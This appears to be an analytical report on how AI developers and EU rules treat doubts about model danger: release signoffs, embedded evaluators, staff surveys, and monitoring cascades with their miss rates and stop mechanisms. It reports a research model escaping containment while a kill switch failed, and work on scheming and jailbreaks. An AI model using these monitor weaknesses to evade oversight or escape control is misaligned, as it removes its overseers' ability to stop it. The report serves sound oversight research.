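Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in May 2025, two people decided together whether a model needed stronger safeguards and whether to deploy it. They were the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee whose job is to make sure the company carries out the policy. Staff first sent them a Capability Report on the model. Before going ahead, the two had to share their decision, the report and any feedback on it with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the board's members.

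If both of them had to agree, either could have held up a release, which no single member of OpenAI's advisory group can do. The policy did not specify what would happen if they disagreed. Other staff had an advisory role. Anthropic asked internal teams to comment on the reports, mainly to improve its methods and sometimes to inform the decision. Employees could also report possible breaches of the policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Reports about that officer could go to the board. Like OpenAI's channel, this one dealt with breaches of the rules and did not suspend a release.

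Anthropic has since revised the policy and now publishes periodic reports on the risks of its models as a group. The August *Risk Report* (2026) covers changes to how the reports are governed and reviewed, and a review that models go through before staff can use them. It also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, of the company's misalignment risk assessment. Claude may catch gaps in the argument that people overlook, but it is reviewing a case for the safety of closely related models. It is therefore a poor substitute for a reviewer whose mistakes are independent of those models' mistakes.

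### Google DeepMind

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is built around "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a severe risk without further protection. When a model reaches one, the company prepares a safety case and releases the model only after the appropriate governance body finds the case adequate. The February 2025 version named several such bodies, including the company's AGI Safety Council and Responsibility and Safety Council.

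This makes a committee's approval a condition of release, so the committee appears to have more formal power than OpenAI's advisory group. But Google DeepMind did not publish how many members must agree, or what a member who disagrees can do. Outsiders can't tell from the framework whether the committee is closer to requiring unanimity, which would give every member a veto, or to following its chair, which would give ordinary members none.

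### Reviewers from outside the company

In September 2026, leaders of the main AI companies committed to letting outside evaluators work inside their organizations with access similar to an employee's. The arrangements that followed give these evaluators better access to the evidence and some freedom to publish their findings, but do not put them in charge of releases.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on October 13 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because the companies feared the findings would reveal trade secrets. Two days later, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had received employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators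 have less access and more limited rights to publish.

Narrow redactions can still remove important evidence. On November 5, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Readers could see METR's conclusion but not the best reasons for believing it. Anthropic's control over the evidence did not stop METR from stating publicly that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

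Anthropic compares these evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison fits the evaluators' access better than their power, because a bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to change its conduct, and METR has no such authority over Anthropic.

OpenAI announced four "embedded assessors" in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on November 16. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Each has a different task:

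| Assessor | Task | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed scope |
| Transluce | Assess the quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks; no payment from OpenAI |
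| Goodfire | Analyse the internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, describes the terms of its pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI also approves individual staff members and decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce will disclose what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

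That restriction on internal models matters for decisions before release, when a model is still internal. If Transluce found something alarming in an unreleased model, it could tell OpenAI but not the public. But the board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings. Transluce can also raise concerns directly with the committee, and can take disputes over access or redactions to the committee and OpenAI's executives.

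An outside reviewer can therefore reach the committee that oversees the chief executive's decisions without the chief executive's permission. This is closer to a power to escalate than anything the Preparedness Framework gives a member of the advisory group. It is not a full power to escalate, because the committee is not required to open a review when Transluce contacts it, nor is OpenAI required to hold a release while the committee considers the matter.

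Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, has somewhat different terms, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes its summary of them. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

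Critics think the assessors will see too little. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards yet exist for such arrangements, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

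These limits affect whether a lone objector is heard. An employee who has raised doubts about a model inside the company without result might want to take them to an outside assessor, who could check them against the evidence. Some employees probably won't try if they have to go through OpenAI first.

Transluce's terms give it no power to stop or delay a release, and OpenAI's tasks for the other three are likewise to investigate and report. OpenAI has used outside evaluations in much the same way since GPT-4. Independent teams test early versions of a model, and OpenAI treats the results as a supplement to its own tests. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the new arrangements "may not amount to much" if findings have little influence on actual decisions. Publicity gives the evaluators some leverage, since a company may not want to release a model shortly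 before a critical report comes out. But that leverage depends on timing and on what the company is allowed to redact, while an escalation rule would work even if the public never heard of the objection.

### Two European rules

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act is a clearer case of one person's doubt stopping an action. It covers remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a name. An organisation using such a system may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate.

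With two verifiers, either one can block action by declining to confirm the match. If each would wrongly confirm a false match 10% of the time, and they err independently, both would do so only 1% of the time. The word "separately" matters because a second verifier who simply trusts the first adds no protection against false matches.

Unlike a single-veto escalation rule, Article 14(5) does not prescribe a fuller review to settle the disagreement when someone refuses to confirm. The refusal blocks the action. But the paragraph requires "at least two" confirmations without capping the number of people asked, so an organisation could keep looking until it found a second person willing to confirm. With three verifiers, it would take two refusals to block the action, which is majority voting. Anyone who copies this rule for model releases would need to fix the panel in advance.

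The Act's other relevant provision, Article 90, covers general-purpose AI models. It allows a scientific panel of independent experts to send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The panel can do this if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the legal conditions for a model with systemic risk. The alert must give reasons. The Commission may then assess the matter, including by requesting documents and evaluating the model.

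A qualified alert works much like a flag, since it requires suspicion rather than proof. But the Commission does not have to investigate, so even an alert that the whole panel supported would not guarantee a full review. The Act leaves the procedure for issuing alerts to separate rules adopted by the Commission, which determine how many experts must agree and therefore whether one expert's suspicion can reach the AI Office.

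### How these procedures compare with a voting rule

Under most of the company procedures, a single decision-maker decides after hearing from advisers. No company publishes how many objections would trigger a full review, so these procedures are neither single-veto nor majority rules.

| Procedure | What one objector can do | Who settles the matter |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: member of the advisory group | Argue for more testing | The group's chair, then the chief executive or a designate |
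| OpenAI: any employee | Prompt an inquiry into a possible breach of the framework | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: Transluce | Take concerns to the board's committee; publish, subject to redactions | Leadership, unless the board steps in |
| Anthropic, 2025 policy: member of staff | Comment on a report, or report a breach anonymously | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 framework: member of a council | Not specified | The governance body |
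| EU biometric rule: one of two verifiers | Block action on a match | Nobody, unless the organisation asks someone else |

A single decision-maker isn't necessarily worse than a voting rule, because a good chair can weigh who is objecting and why, rather than just count flags. In the version of the five-reviewer example where half of the dangerous models are subtle and often draw only one flag, a single-veto rule escalates 97.5% of dangerous models and 41% of safe ones. A chair might instead always escalate when two or more reviewers object, and act on a lone objection 90% of the time when the model is dangerous but only 30% of the time when it is safe. This chair would escalate 96.5% of dangerous models but only 18% of safe ones.

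A chair who dismisses every lone objection escalates only 87% of the dangerous models, and one who waits for a majority escalates 70%. OpenAI's framework doesn't distinguish the good chair from these two, because all three would be following the procedure correctly. Under that framework, an objection also has to persuade both the chair and then the chief executive. If each would act on a sound lone objection 70% of the time, and they judged independently, about half of such objections would lead to a full review.

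OpenAI could adopt a single-veto escalation rule with few changes. It already has the deep dive, and could let any member of the advisory group demand one, with a deadline so that the demand could not delay a release indefinitely. Changing the clause that lets leadership decide without the group would be harder. As long as that clause applies without exception, the chief executive could release the model before the deep dive had finished.

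## What happens when testers cannot rule out a danger, or disagree about it?

AI companies have sometimes given a model stricter safeguards because they could not rule out a danger. Anthropic did this in May 2025, and OpenAI did it in July 2025 and August 2026. Disagreement among individuals has had less visible effect. When five of 16 Anthropic employees gave worrying answers in a survey about the model Claude Opus 4.6, the company asked them to clarify. It then concluded that none of the 16 thought the model had reached the capability level in question.

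### What testers produce and what a signoff means

Testing before a release produces scores, trial results and expert opinions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 contains all three for biology. Automated tests scored the model on laboratory and design tasks. In an uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, PhD-level experts used Opus 4.6 to write instructions for reconstructing a virus. Their instructions averaged 6.6 critical failures out of a possible 18. More than a dozen experts also red-teamed the model. They generally agreed that it sped up research but did not consistently produce new biological ideas.

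The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive, not these experts, decided whether to release the model. They also had a separate team's criticism of the staff report on the model. A signoff here is a judgement that certain safeguards are enough, given the findings. The two can sign off even if the red-teamers found problems or would have decided differently.

### Does one serious finding hold up a release?

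A single finding carries the most weight when other people can reproduce it. A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model past its safety rules, and a "universal" jailbreak works across many requests. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a team that patches every universal jailbreak discovered after launch. OpenAI also worked with 16 red-teamers to look for jailbreaks. If one of them finds a jailbreak that works, it doesn't matter that the other 15 missed it, so a vote would be pointless. But a jailbreak leads to a patch, without necessarily delaying or withdrawing the product.

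Companies weigh findings about a model's capabilities together. Many of Anthropic's tests have a "rule-out" threshold, a score below which the company can dismiss a danger. A score above the threshold means the company can no longer dismiss the danger on the basis of that test, though it doesn't prove that the danger exists. Opus 4.6 was the first Claude model to cross this threshold on all six tasks in a computational biology set. Anthropic still judged that the model fell short of the company's next capability level for biological weapons, citing the errors in the virus trial.

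If Anthropic had applied a single-veto rule to its tests, any one of those six scores would have forced a full review. Arguably, the virus trial and the red-teaming already were that review. If so, the outcome depended on how much weight Anthropic gave the trial, and Anthropic had recently changed its standard for it. In earlier rounds, an average below 4.5 critical failures counted as an important warning sign. After consulting experts, Anthropic lowered the figure to 1.8, so a model now has to help people much more before the result counts as a warning. The average for Opus 4.6 was above both figures.

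Anthropic is stricter when it combines scores from different versions of a model. It tested several versions saved during training and based its assessment on the highest score any of them achieved, so one capable version was enough to raise the assessment, even if the released version did worse.

### The "cannot rule out" standard

Under a "cannot rule out" standard, a company applies stricter safeguards unless it has good evidence that a model is not dangerous. Anthropic described such a standard in May 2025. Its policy required stronger protections if a model had reached a capability threshold, or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below it. An inconclusive test therefore led to more protection, whereas it would have changed nothing if the policy had required proof of danger.

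The standard suits capability tests because they can easily underestimate a model. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound on what a model can do. While the biosecurity group SecureBio was testing ChatGPT Agent, the product seemed to change, and it began answering after one short step of reasoning. It then scored below an older model on some tests. Opus 4.6 made a piece of code 190 times faster with Anthropic's standard tools, but 427 times faster with experimental ones. A tester with only the standard tools would have missed the larger speedup.

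How close this standard comes to a single-veto rule depends on whose doubt counts. The two are the same if any competent tester's unanswered objection means the company has not ruled out the danger. But if only the chief executive's doubt counts, the company could still treat the danger as ruled out when a whole team of testers is worried. The companies' accounts of their decisions don't show whose doubt counts, because they present the doubt as the company's own.

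The standard must also state how much doubt is enough to escalate, since some doubt nearly always remains. Anthropic had what it called a substantial degree of uncertainty about Opus 4.6's biological capabilities, but it kept the existing level of safeguards. It later judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon. It expressed some uncertainty about that judgement too, and again kept the same biological safeguards. In the five-reviewer example, if missing a danger is as bad as doing 1,000 full reviews, any chance of danger above 1 in 1,000 justifies a full review, so a finding of "probably safe" is not enough to skip it.

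### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections against sophisticated attackers other than governments. All its earlier models had needed only ASL-2. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told TIME that Opus 4 was better than earlier models at advising novices on making biological weapons in internal tests. Anthropic had not determined whether the model needed ASL-3, but it had ruled out a need for anything stronger.

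The company added classifiers that block a narrow range of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered rewards for finding ways around them. It also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. One requires two people to authorise access, and another limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, which makes files as large as the weights harder to steal.

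All this took engineering work and what Anthropic called moderate extra computing, and the classifiers may sometimes block harmless questions. But the doubt did not have to delay the release, because the company had begun preparing the protections early. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need them but that the company expected later models might.

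Anthropic said it might remove the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. In an ordinary escalation, the release waits for the full review. Here the company could release the model with safeguards while the review continued, so it could act on a doubt without delaying the release. This works only if the safeguards can contain the danger in the meantime.

### ChatGPT Agent

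OpenAI took such a precaution on mixed evidence in July 2025, when it rated ChatGPT Agent High for biological and chemical risk. The product can browse the web and carry out long tasks. A High rating means that a product could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent could do this.

SecureBio's testers were the most worried. They gave the agent ten very hard biology questions that required searching the literature, and it answered four, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. After about ten hours of red-teaming, two virologists found that the agent could handle complex requests in one go, which gave a clearer path to harm. But Signature Science's experts found that it gave no significant help with designing new and feasible biological threats. The agent also scored no higher than earlier models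 on virology troubleshooting questions.

Seven more experts spent three to five hours each with a version without safeguards. They thought it could greatly help people who already had laboratory experience, but that a novice would still need practical skills. Some of its mistakes could set a partly trained person back by months. So much of the worrying evidence was about people with some training, but the High level is about novices.

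OpenAI justified the rating without relying on an answer to that question. Its earlier models were already close to the High level, and it reasoned that several small improvements could together bring a model to that level. This is a good argument against comparing each model only with the one before. If every step is small, reviewers may never see a reason to object, even when the total change is dangerous.

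The Safety Advisory Group recommended the rating, but OpenAI did not publish how its members' views differed. In a public post quoted by Fortune (2025), Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote that it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards.

OpenAI trained the agent to refuse detailed help with biology that could also serve a weapon, added automated checks on all its traffic, and banned users who sought biological weapons. OpenAI accepted that these measures would sometimes block safe uses in order to catch more of the dangerous ones. On a deliberately difficult test set, about 35% of the conversations that the main monitor flagged were acceptable, though the figure would differ in everyday use. *ChatGPT Agent*, a commentary on the launch, criticizes OpenAI for not saying whether it had also put in place the security controls that go with a High rating.

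The precaution soon became routine. OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same rating in almost the same words. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that by December 2025 the company was assuming that new models could pose a "high" risk. When a company assumes the danger from the start, the safeguards apply without anyone having to object.

### Astra

The doubt about Astra was more disruptive. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, confirmed that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra, its unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI had reached this conclusion only the night before, based on expert opinions and a few days of internal tests. It immediately paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent.

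By September 1, OpenAI had enough evidence to call Astra Critical. The model had scored 100% on a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. Because it might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer ones. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also watched it break out of a well-protected browser and take full control of a well-protected operating system.

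If OpenAI had required proof of danger before pausing, the work would have continued for those 25 days, and the company would have been running one of the most capable hacking systems in existence under security designed for weaker models. The delay was also short compared with the time it takes to build such a model, so this is the strongest of the three cases for acting on a doubt.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists the drawbacks of the changes. The company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold until August 28. The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. OpenAI also warned users that Astra's safeguards would sometimes stop legitimate work. The company made the changes partly because of the doubt about Astra and partly in response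 to the attack on Hugging Face, which involved a different model.

OpenAI was not monitoring the model responsible for that attack, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company had underestimated what the model could do. No escalation threshold, however low, would have helped if no reviewer had enough doubt about the model to flag it.

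OpenAI now applies the same standard to individual alerts. When its monitors raise a top-priority alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Because of the time limit, staff can't keep the activity running by continuing to argue about the alert.

In all three cases the company acted on the doubt and announced that it had. Companies have less reason to publicise doubts they dismiss, so these cases can't show how often they dismiss one. Anthropic's staff surveys are more informative, because they include the answers of people whose concerns did not prevail.

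### The staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's policy set a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. By February 2026 the company could no longer use its automated tests to show that a model was below the threshold, because Opus 4.6 had passed most of them. The company based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

The survey question was whether improvements to the model's tools were more than 50% likely to make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven people thought this was unlikely, three thought it was likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

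Some of the five gave other answers that didn't fit, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five directly and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It concluded that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

METR, the nonprofit evaluator, examined this conclusion in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). One of the five had never directly said the chance was below 50%, so METR suggested reporting instead that one person had not answered directly and that the other 15 put the chance below 50% after the follow-up.

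METR's more serious objection was to the answer options. The most reassuring one was "unlikely", which meant anything below 50%, so even 16 such answers would have been compatible with a 40% chance that the model could replace a junior researcher. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1% or letting people give any percentage.

METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the months of public use after the release, during which nobody credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field of science. That supports Anthropic's conclusion but not its method, since Anthropic made its decision before the public had used the model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, likewise thought the release was acceptable but was alarmed that it had depended on a staff survey.

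### How different rules would have treated the answers

Anthropic ran a similar survey of 18 people about a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. The company suspected that following up with respondents would lower these numbers, as it had before, but did not do so. It described the results as consistent with the model being unable to replace such an employee.

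Mowshowitz objected that this was the wrong test, because the results were also consistent with the model being one. That objection is correct under a "cannot rule out" standard, but Anthropic's threshold had changed by then. A model now had to be able to replace the company's whole research staff or roughly double the pace of AI progress, so answering "yes" in the survey no longer meant claiming that the model had crossed the threshold. The company based its decision mainly on its experience using the model at work.

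If we treat each worrying answer as a flag, including the 50% estimates, the rules give these results:

| Answers | Flags | Single-veto | Majority | Two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, first answers | 5 of 16 | Full review | No review (needs 9) | No review (needs 11) |
| Opus 4.6, Anthropic's count after follow-up | 0 of 16 | No review | No review | No review |
| Opus 4.6, if the unanswered flag stands | 1 of 16 | Full review | No review | No review |
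| Mythos Preview, first answers | 5 of 18 | Full review | No review (needs 10) | No review (needs 12) |

Whether Anthropic or METR counted the last respondent correctly affects the result only under the single-veto rule. Anthropic had set no number in advance, but it expected a model over the threshold to receive many "yes" answers across most or all kinds of work, which is closer to a majority or supermajority rule.

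A single veto would be a poor rule for a survey of this size. If each employee independently had a 10% chance of giving a worrying answer about a model below the threshold, as on the panel of five, at least one of 16 would do so 81% of the time. Five or more would do so only 1.7% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation for five such answers. Either some respondents had noticed a real problem, or the question was confusing. If confusion raised the rate to 30%, five or more worrying answers would occur 55% of the time.

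The choice of rule may have mattered little for Opus 4.6, because Anthropic had already promised a fuller examination. When it released the previous model, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every more capable frontier model, so that it would not have to rely on difficult judgements about the threshold. The five doubts were therefore not needed to trigger the report for Opus 4.6. However, Anthropic published that report a few days after the launch, and a single-veto rule might have required Anthropic to finish it before the release.

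### Clearing up a misunderstanding or talking dissenters round

There is good evidence that some of the five respondents misunderstood the question. Their other survey answers conflicted with the idea that the model could replace a colleague, and "drop-in replacement" is easy to interpret too loosely. An employer who noticed such a conflict would be careless not to ask about it. METR saw summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed people hard.

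The procedure could still have produced the same result by pressuring staff. Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied more risk, so the follow-up could lower the number of flags but not raise it. Some of the other 11 may have pictured too hard a test, and nobody asked them. METR pointed out that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. Staff had also read in the survey that it was a main input to the safety decision, and that the key question was about abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. Research on conformity, covered in a later section, gives some reason to take the possibility of pressure seriously.

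The published evidence favours a misunderstanding for at least some of the five, but it can't rule out pressure for the rest. Anthropic's description of some of the changes, "more pessimistic views upon reflection", fits either explanation, because a person might reflect after a colleague clarified the definition or after a colleague seemed surprised.

A better record would include each person's reasons, written down before anyone contacted them, the exact follow-up message, and its sender's name. It would also include each person's new answer to the same question, or note that there wasn't one. Anthropic could send the clarified question to all 16 and let them answer anonymously. If about five people still gave worrying answers, whoever spoke to them privately had probably persuaded some of them to change their answers. If almost nobody did, the original wording had probably caused the worrying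 answers.

Outside reviewers have tried a more formal way of recording doubts. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes how six reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly working against its developers. The reviewers first read the argument separately and listed their own concerns, so that nobody's first opinion depended on a colleague's. They then attached each doubt, which they called a "defeater", to the specific claim it threatened.

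One of those claims was that causing severe harm would require the stealth of a top human. The reviewers pointed to the faulty CrowdStrike software update of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million computers without any stealth. Even if a majority accepts the claim, someone has to show why a counterexample like that doesn't apply or else weaken the claim.

Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether Google DeepMind used its safety case when deciding to release the model, so it is unclear whether these doubts could have affected a release. But the method would suit a staff survey. The one indirect answer about Opus 4.6 would have stayed listed as an open doubt until the employee withdrew it or someone answered it.

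## How do automated monitors pass one alarm on to closer review?

Anthropic could ask each of five doubtful employees what they had meant, but no company can do that for every alarm from a monitor that reads millions of exchanges. Companies instead use cascades, in which a monitor that is cheap to run passes the exchanges it flags to a more thorough one. Like a lone reviewer's flag under a single-veto rule, the first monitor's flag is enough to escalate a case but not to block it.

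*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* traces the technique to Viola and Jones's 2001 work on detecting objects in images, where a first layer that needed little computation rejected most candidates and left the heavy computation for the ambiguous ones. In 2023 Greenblatt and colleagues proposed monitoring AI with a mixture of weak models that developers trust, strong models that they don't, and people, whose time is expensive. A well-designed cascade of these performed much better than any one alone.

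### What a second look adds

Suppose an AI agent takes a million actions, of which 100 are dangerous. The first monitor flags 95% of the dangerous actions and 5% of the safe ones. The second monitor reviews only the flagged actions and confirms the flag for 90% of the dangerous ones and 2% of the safe ones.

| | Dangerous actions | Safe actions | Share that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 100 | 999,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
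| First monitor flags | 95 | 49,995 | 1 in 527 |
| Both monitors flag | 85.5 | 1,000 | 1 in 13 |

If the first monitor could block actions by itself, it would stop nearly 50,000 safe ones along with the 95 dangerous ones. The second monitor cuts the false alarms to about 1,000, but it also wrongly clears nine or ten dangerous actions. If the second monitor uses 100 times as much computing per action as the first, the cascade uses about 6% of the computing needed to run the second monitor on everything.

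Even a perfect second monitor would only raise the number of dangerous actions caught from about 85 to 95, because the first monitor misses the other five. Designers therefore make the first monitor oversensitive, although the returns diminish. If it flagged twice as many safe actions to catch half of those five, the cascade would catch about two more dangerous actions, but it would raise twice as many false alarms and use nearly twice as much computation.

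Correlated errors affect a cascade differently from a single-veto panel. Suppose the first monitor misses five of 100 dangerous actions, and the second would miss ten if it read everything. If the first monitor's five misses are among the second's ten, the cascade still catches 90. If the two monitors miss entirely different actions, it catches only 85. So shared misses do no extra harm when both monitors must flag an action, but they remove most of the benefit of a panel on which one flag is enough. Shared false alarms do harm a cascade, because the second monitor can't clear a safe action that it also mistakes for a dangerous one.

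### OpenAI's layers

The monitoring system that OpenAI described on October 29, 2026 watches for misaligned models and unauthorised behaviour by agents inside the company. It has four automated layers, numbered 0 to 3, followed by a human response.

Layer 0 consists of activation probes. *Rogue AI agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that they check internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) the model produces, and escalate worrying signals. A probe needs little extra computation because the model has already computed the activity that the probe reads. The post also cautions that finding meaningful signals inside a model doesn't prove that reading them is safer than watching what the model does.

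At Layer 1, another AI model reviews the case and can give a verdict on the material it receives. Layer 2 is an investigative agent, which can work in several steps and follow up a suspicion. Layer 3 is an automated investigation, after which people have to decide what to do. Each step takes more computing or more of people's time than the last, so it makes sense only for fewer cases.

A long cascade can lose many dangerous cases even if every layer is good. If each of four automated layers passed on 95% of the dangerous cases it received, and every case had to go through all four, only 81% would reach a person. At 90% per layer, 66% would. Adding a layer to a cascade can therefore reduce the number of dangerous cases that get escalated, whereas adding a reviewer to a single-veto panel can only increase it.

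OpenAI reportedly also sends the second layer a random 5% of the cases that the probes did not flag. Without this sample, the company would learn about the probes' false alarms but not their misses, because the second layer would receive only flagged cases. Since every unflagged case has the same chance of being selected, OpenAI could estimate the total number of misses from the sample. If the second layer found three dangerous cases in it, the probes would have missed an estimated 60 or so in all.

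The sample is a weak safety net. In the example of a million actions, it would catch at least one of the five missed dangerous actions only about a quarter of the time. It would also send about 47,500 extra actions to the second monitor, nearly doubling that monitor's work. The extra work is worthwhile mainly because the sample gives a rough estimate of how many dangerous actions the probes miss. Even if they had missed 59, there would be a 5% chance that the sample included none of them. The estimate will also be too low if the second monitor tends to overlook the same actions as the probes.

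OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has red-teamers look for weaknesses. In the test on past incidents, the monitors reportedly flagged 79.6% of them as urgent. Including alerts at the level of an ordinary security investigation raises the figure to 90.3%, and adding those at the level of misalignment research raises it to 91.4%.

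About 12% of all the incidents received a lower-priority alert and about 9% received none, so the system still flagged most of the incidents it did not treat as urgent. A lower-priority alert may help researchers understand what a model did, but it could easily come too late to stop the model. For an incident that is still under way, the most relevant figure is therefore the 79.6% that the system treated as urgent.

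Even that figure could be optimistic, because a company can test its monitors only on incidents that somebody or something noticed. Incidents that went unnoticed are probably harder to detect.

### From an alert to a stop

In one reported case at OpenAI, an alert went out at 10:02 and someone acknowledged it at 10:05, but the activity did not stop until 12:34, nearly two and a half hours later. A more sensitive monitor would not have shortened that delay, because the alert had already gone out.

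OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for tracking and stopping the company's research jobs. It covers training, evaluation and data processing, and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that the monitoring system sends Control Room the identifier of the job to stop. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks the job's permission and refuses the request. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache in that permission check, and OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

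Those 35 seconds start at the decision to stop, so they don't include the time people take to decide. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for disproving a top-priority alert covers that time. If staff used the full half hour and then stopped the job through Control Room, the activity would end about 31 minutes after the alert, compared with 152 minutes in the reported case. A fast agent can still do a lot of damage in half an hour.

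Depending on the risk, a monitor can pause a job directly without waiting for a person, 凤凰网 reports. The job then stays paused during the closer review. For a research job this is often a reasonable tradeoff, because the company can resume the job after a false alarm but may not be able to undo what a dangerous job has done.

The stop mechanism can also break. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a research model got out of a restricted training environment on September 20, and that OpenAI's kill switch failed. Control Room is designed so that if it goes down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until Control Room is working again. This applies the "everyone must approve" wording to machines, because no response from Control Room counts as a refusal. The drawback is that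 an ordinary technical fault could halt all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs at once.

OpenAI also monitors agents that its customers build, but an alarm doesn't always stop these agents. OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring* covers agents that handle sensitive data or make destructive changes. A flag means that someone should review the agent's actions, but it doesn't establish that the agent disobeyed its instructions or that the user broke a rule. The monitor works asynchronously, so the agent doesn't wait for its result before acting.

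Whether this monitor can stop a conversation depends on how the customer's software connects to OpenAI. For some connections, the system can recognise later requests as part of the same conversation and block them. For others, OpenAI can alert the customer but does not stop the conversation automatically, so a flag has no effect unless the customer has someone ready to act on the alert. The system does not monitor requests made through OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface.

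### Cascades that screen conversations

Anthropic and Google have each published a cascade that looks for attempts to misuse a chatbot. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a third, which checks the actions of the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The three differ in what the first stage reads and in how much the second stage affects the final decision.

| Cascade | Danger | What the first stage reads | What the second stage does |
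|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | The model's internal activity over the whole exchange | A separate classifier scores the exchange, and the system averages the two scores |
| Gemini probes | Help with cyberattacks | The model's internal activity on the user's input | A language model judges cases with inconclusive scores |
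| Claude Code auto mode | Actions the user did not authorise | The user's messages and the agent's actions | The same classifier reasons through the case and decides |

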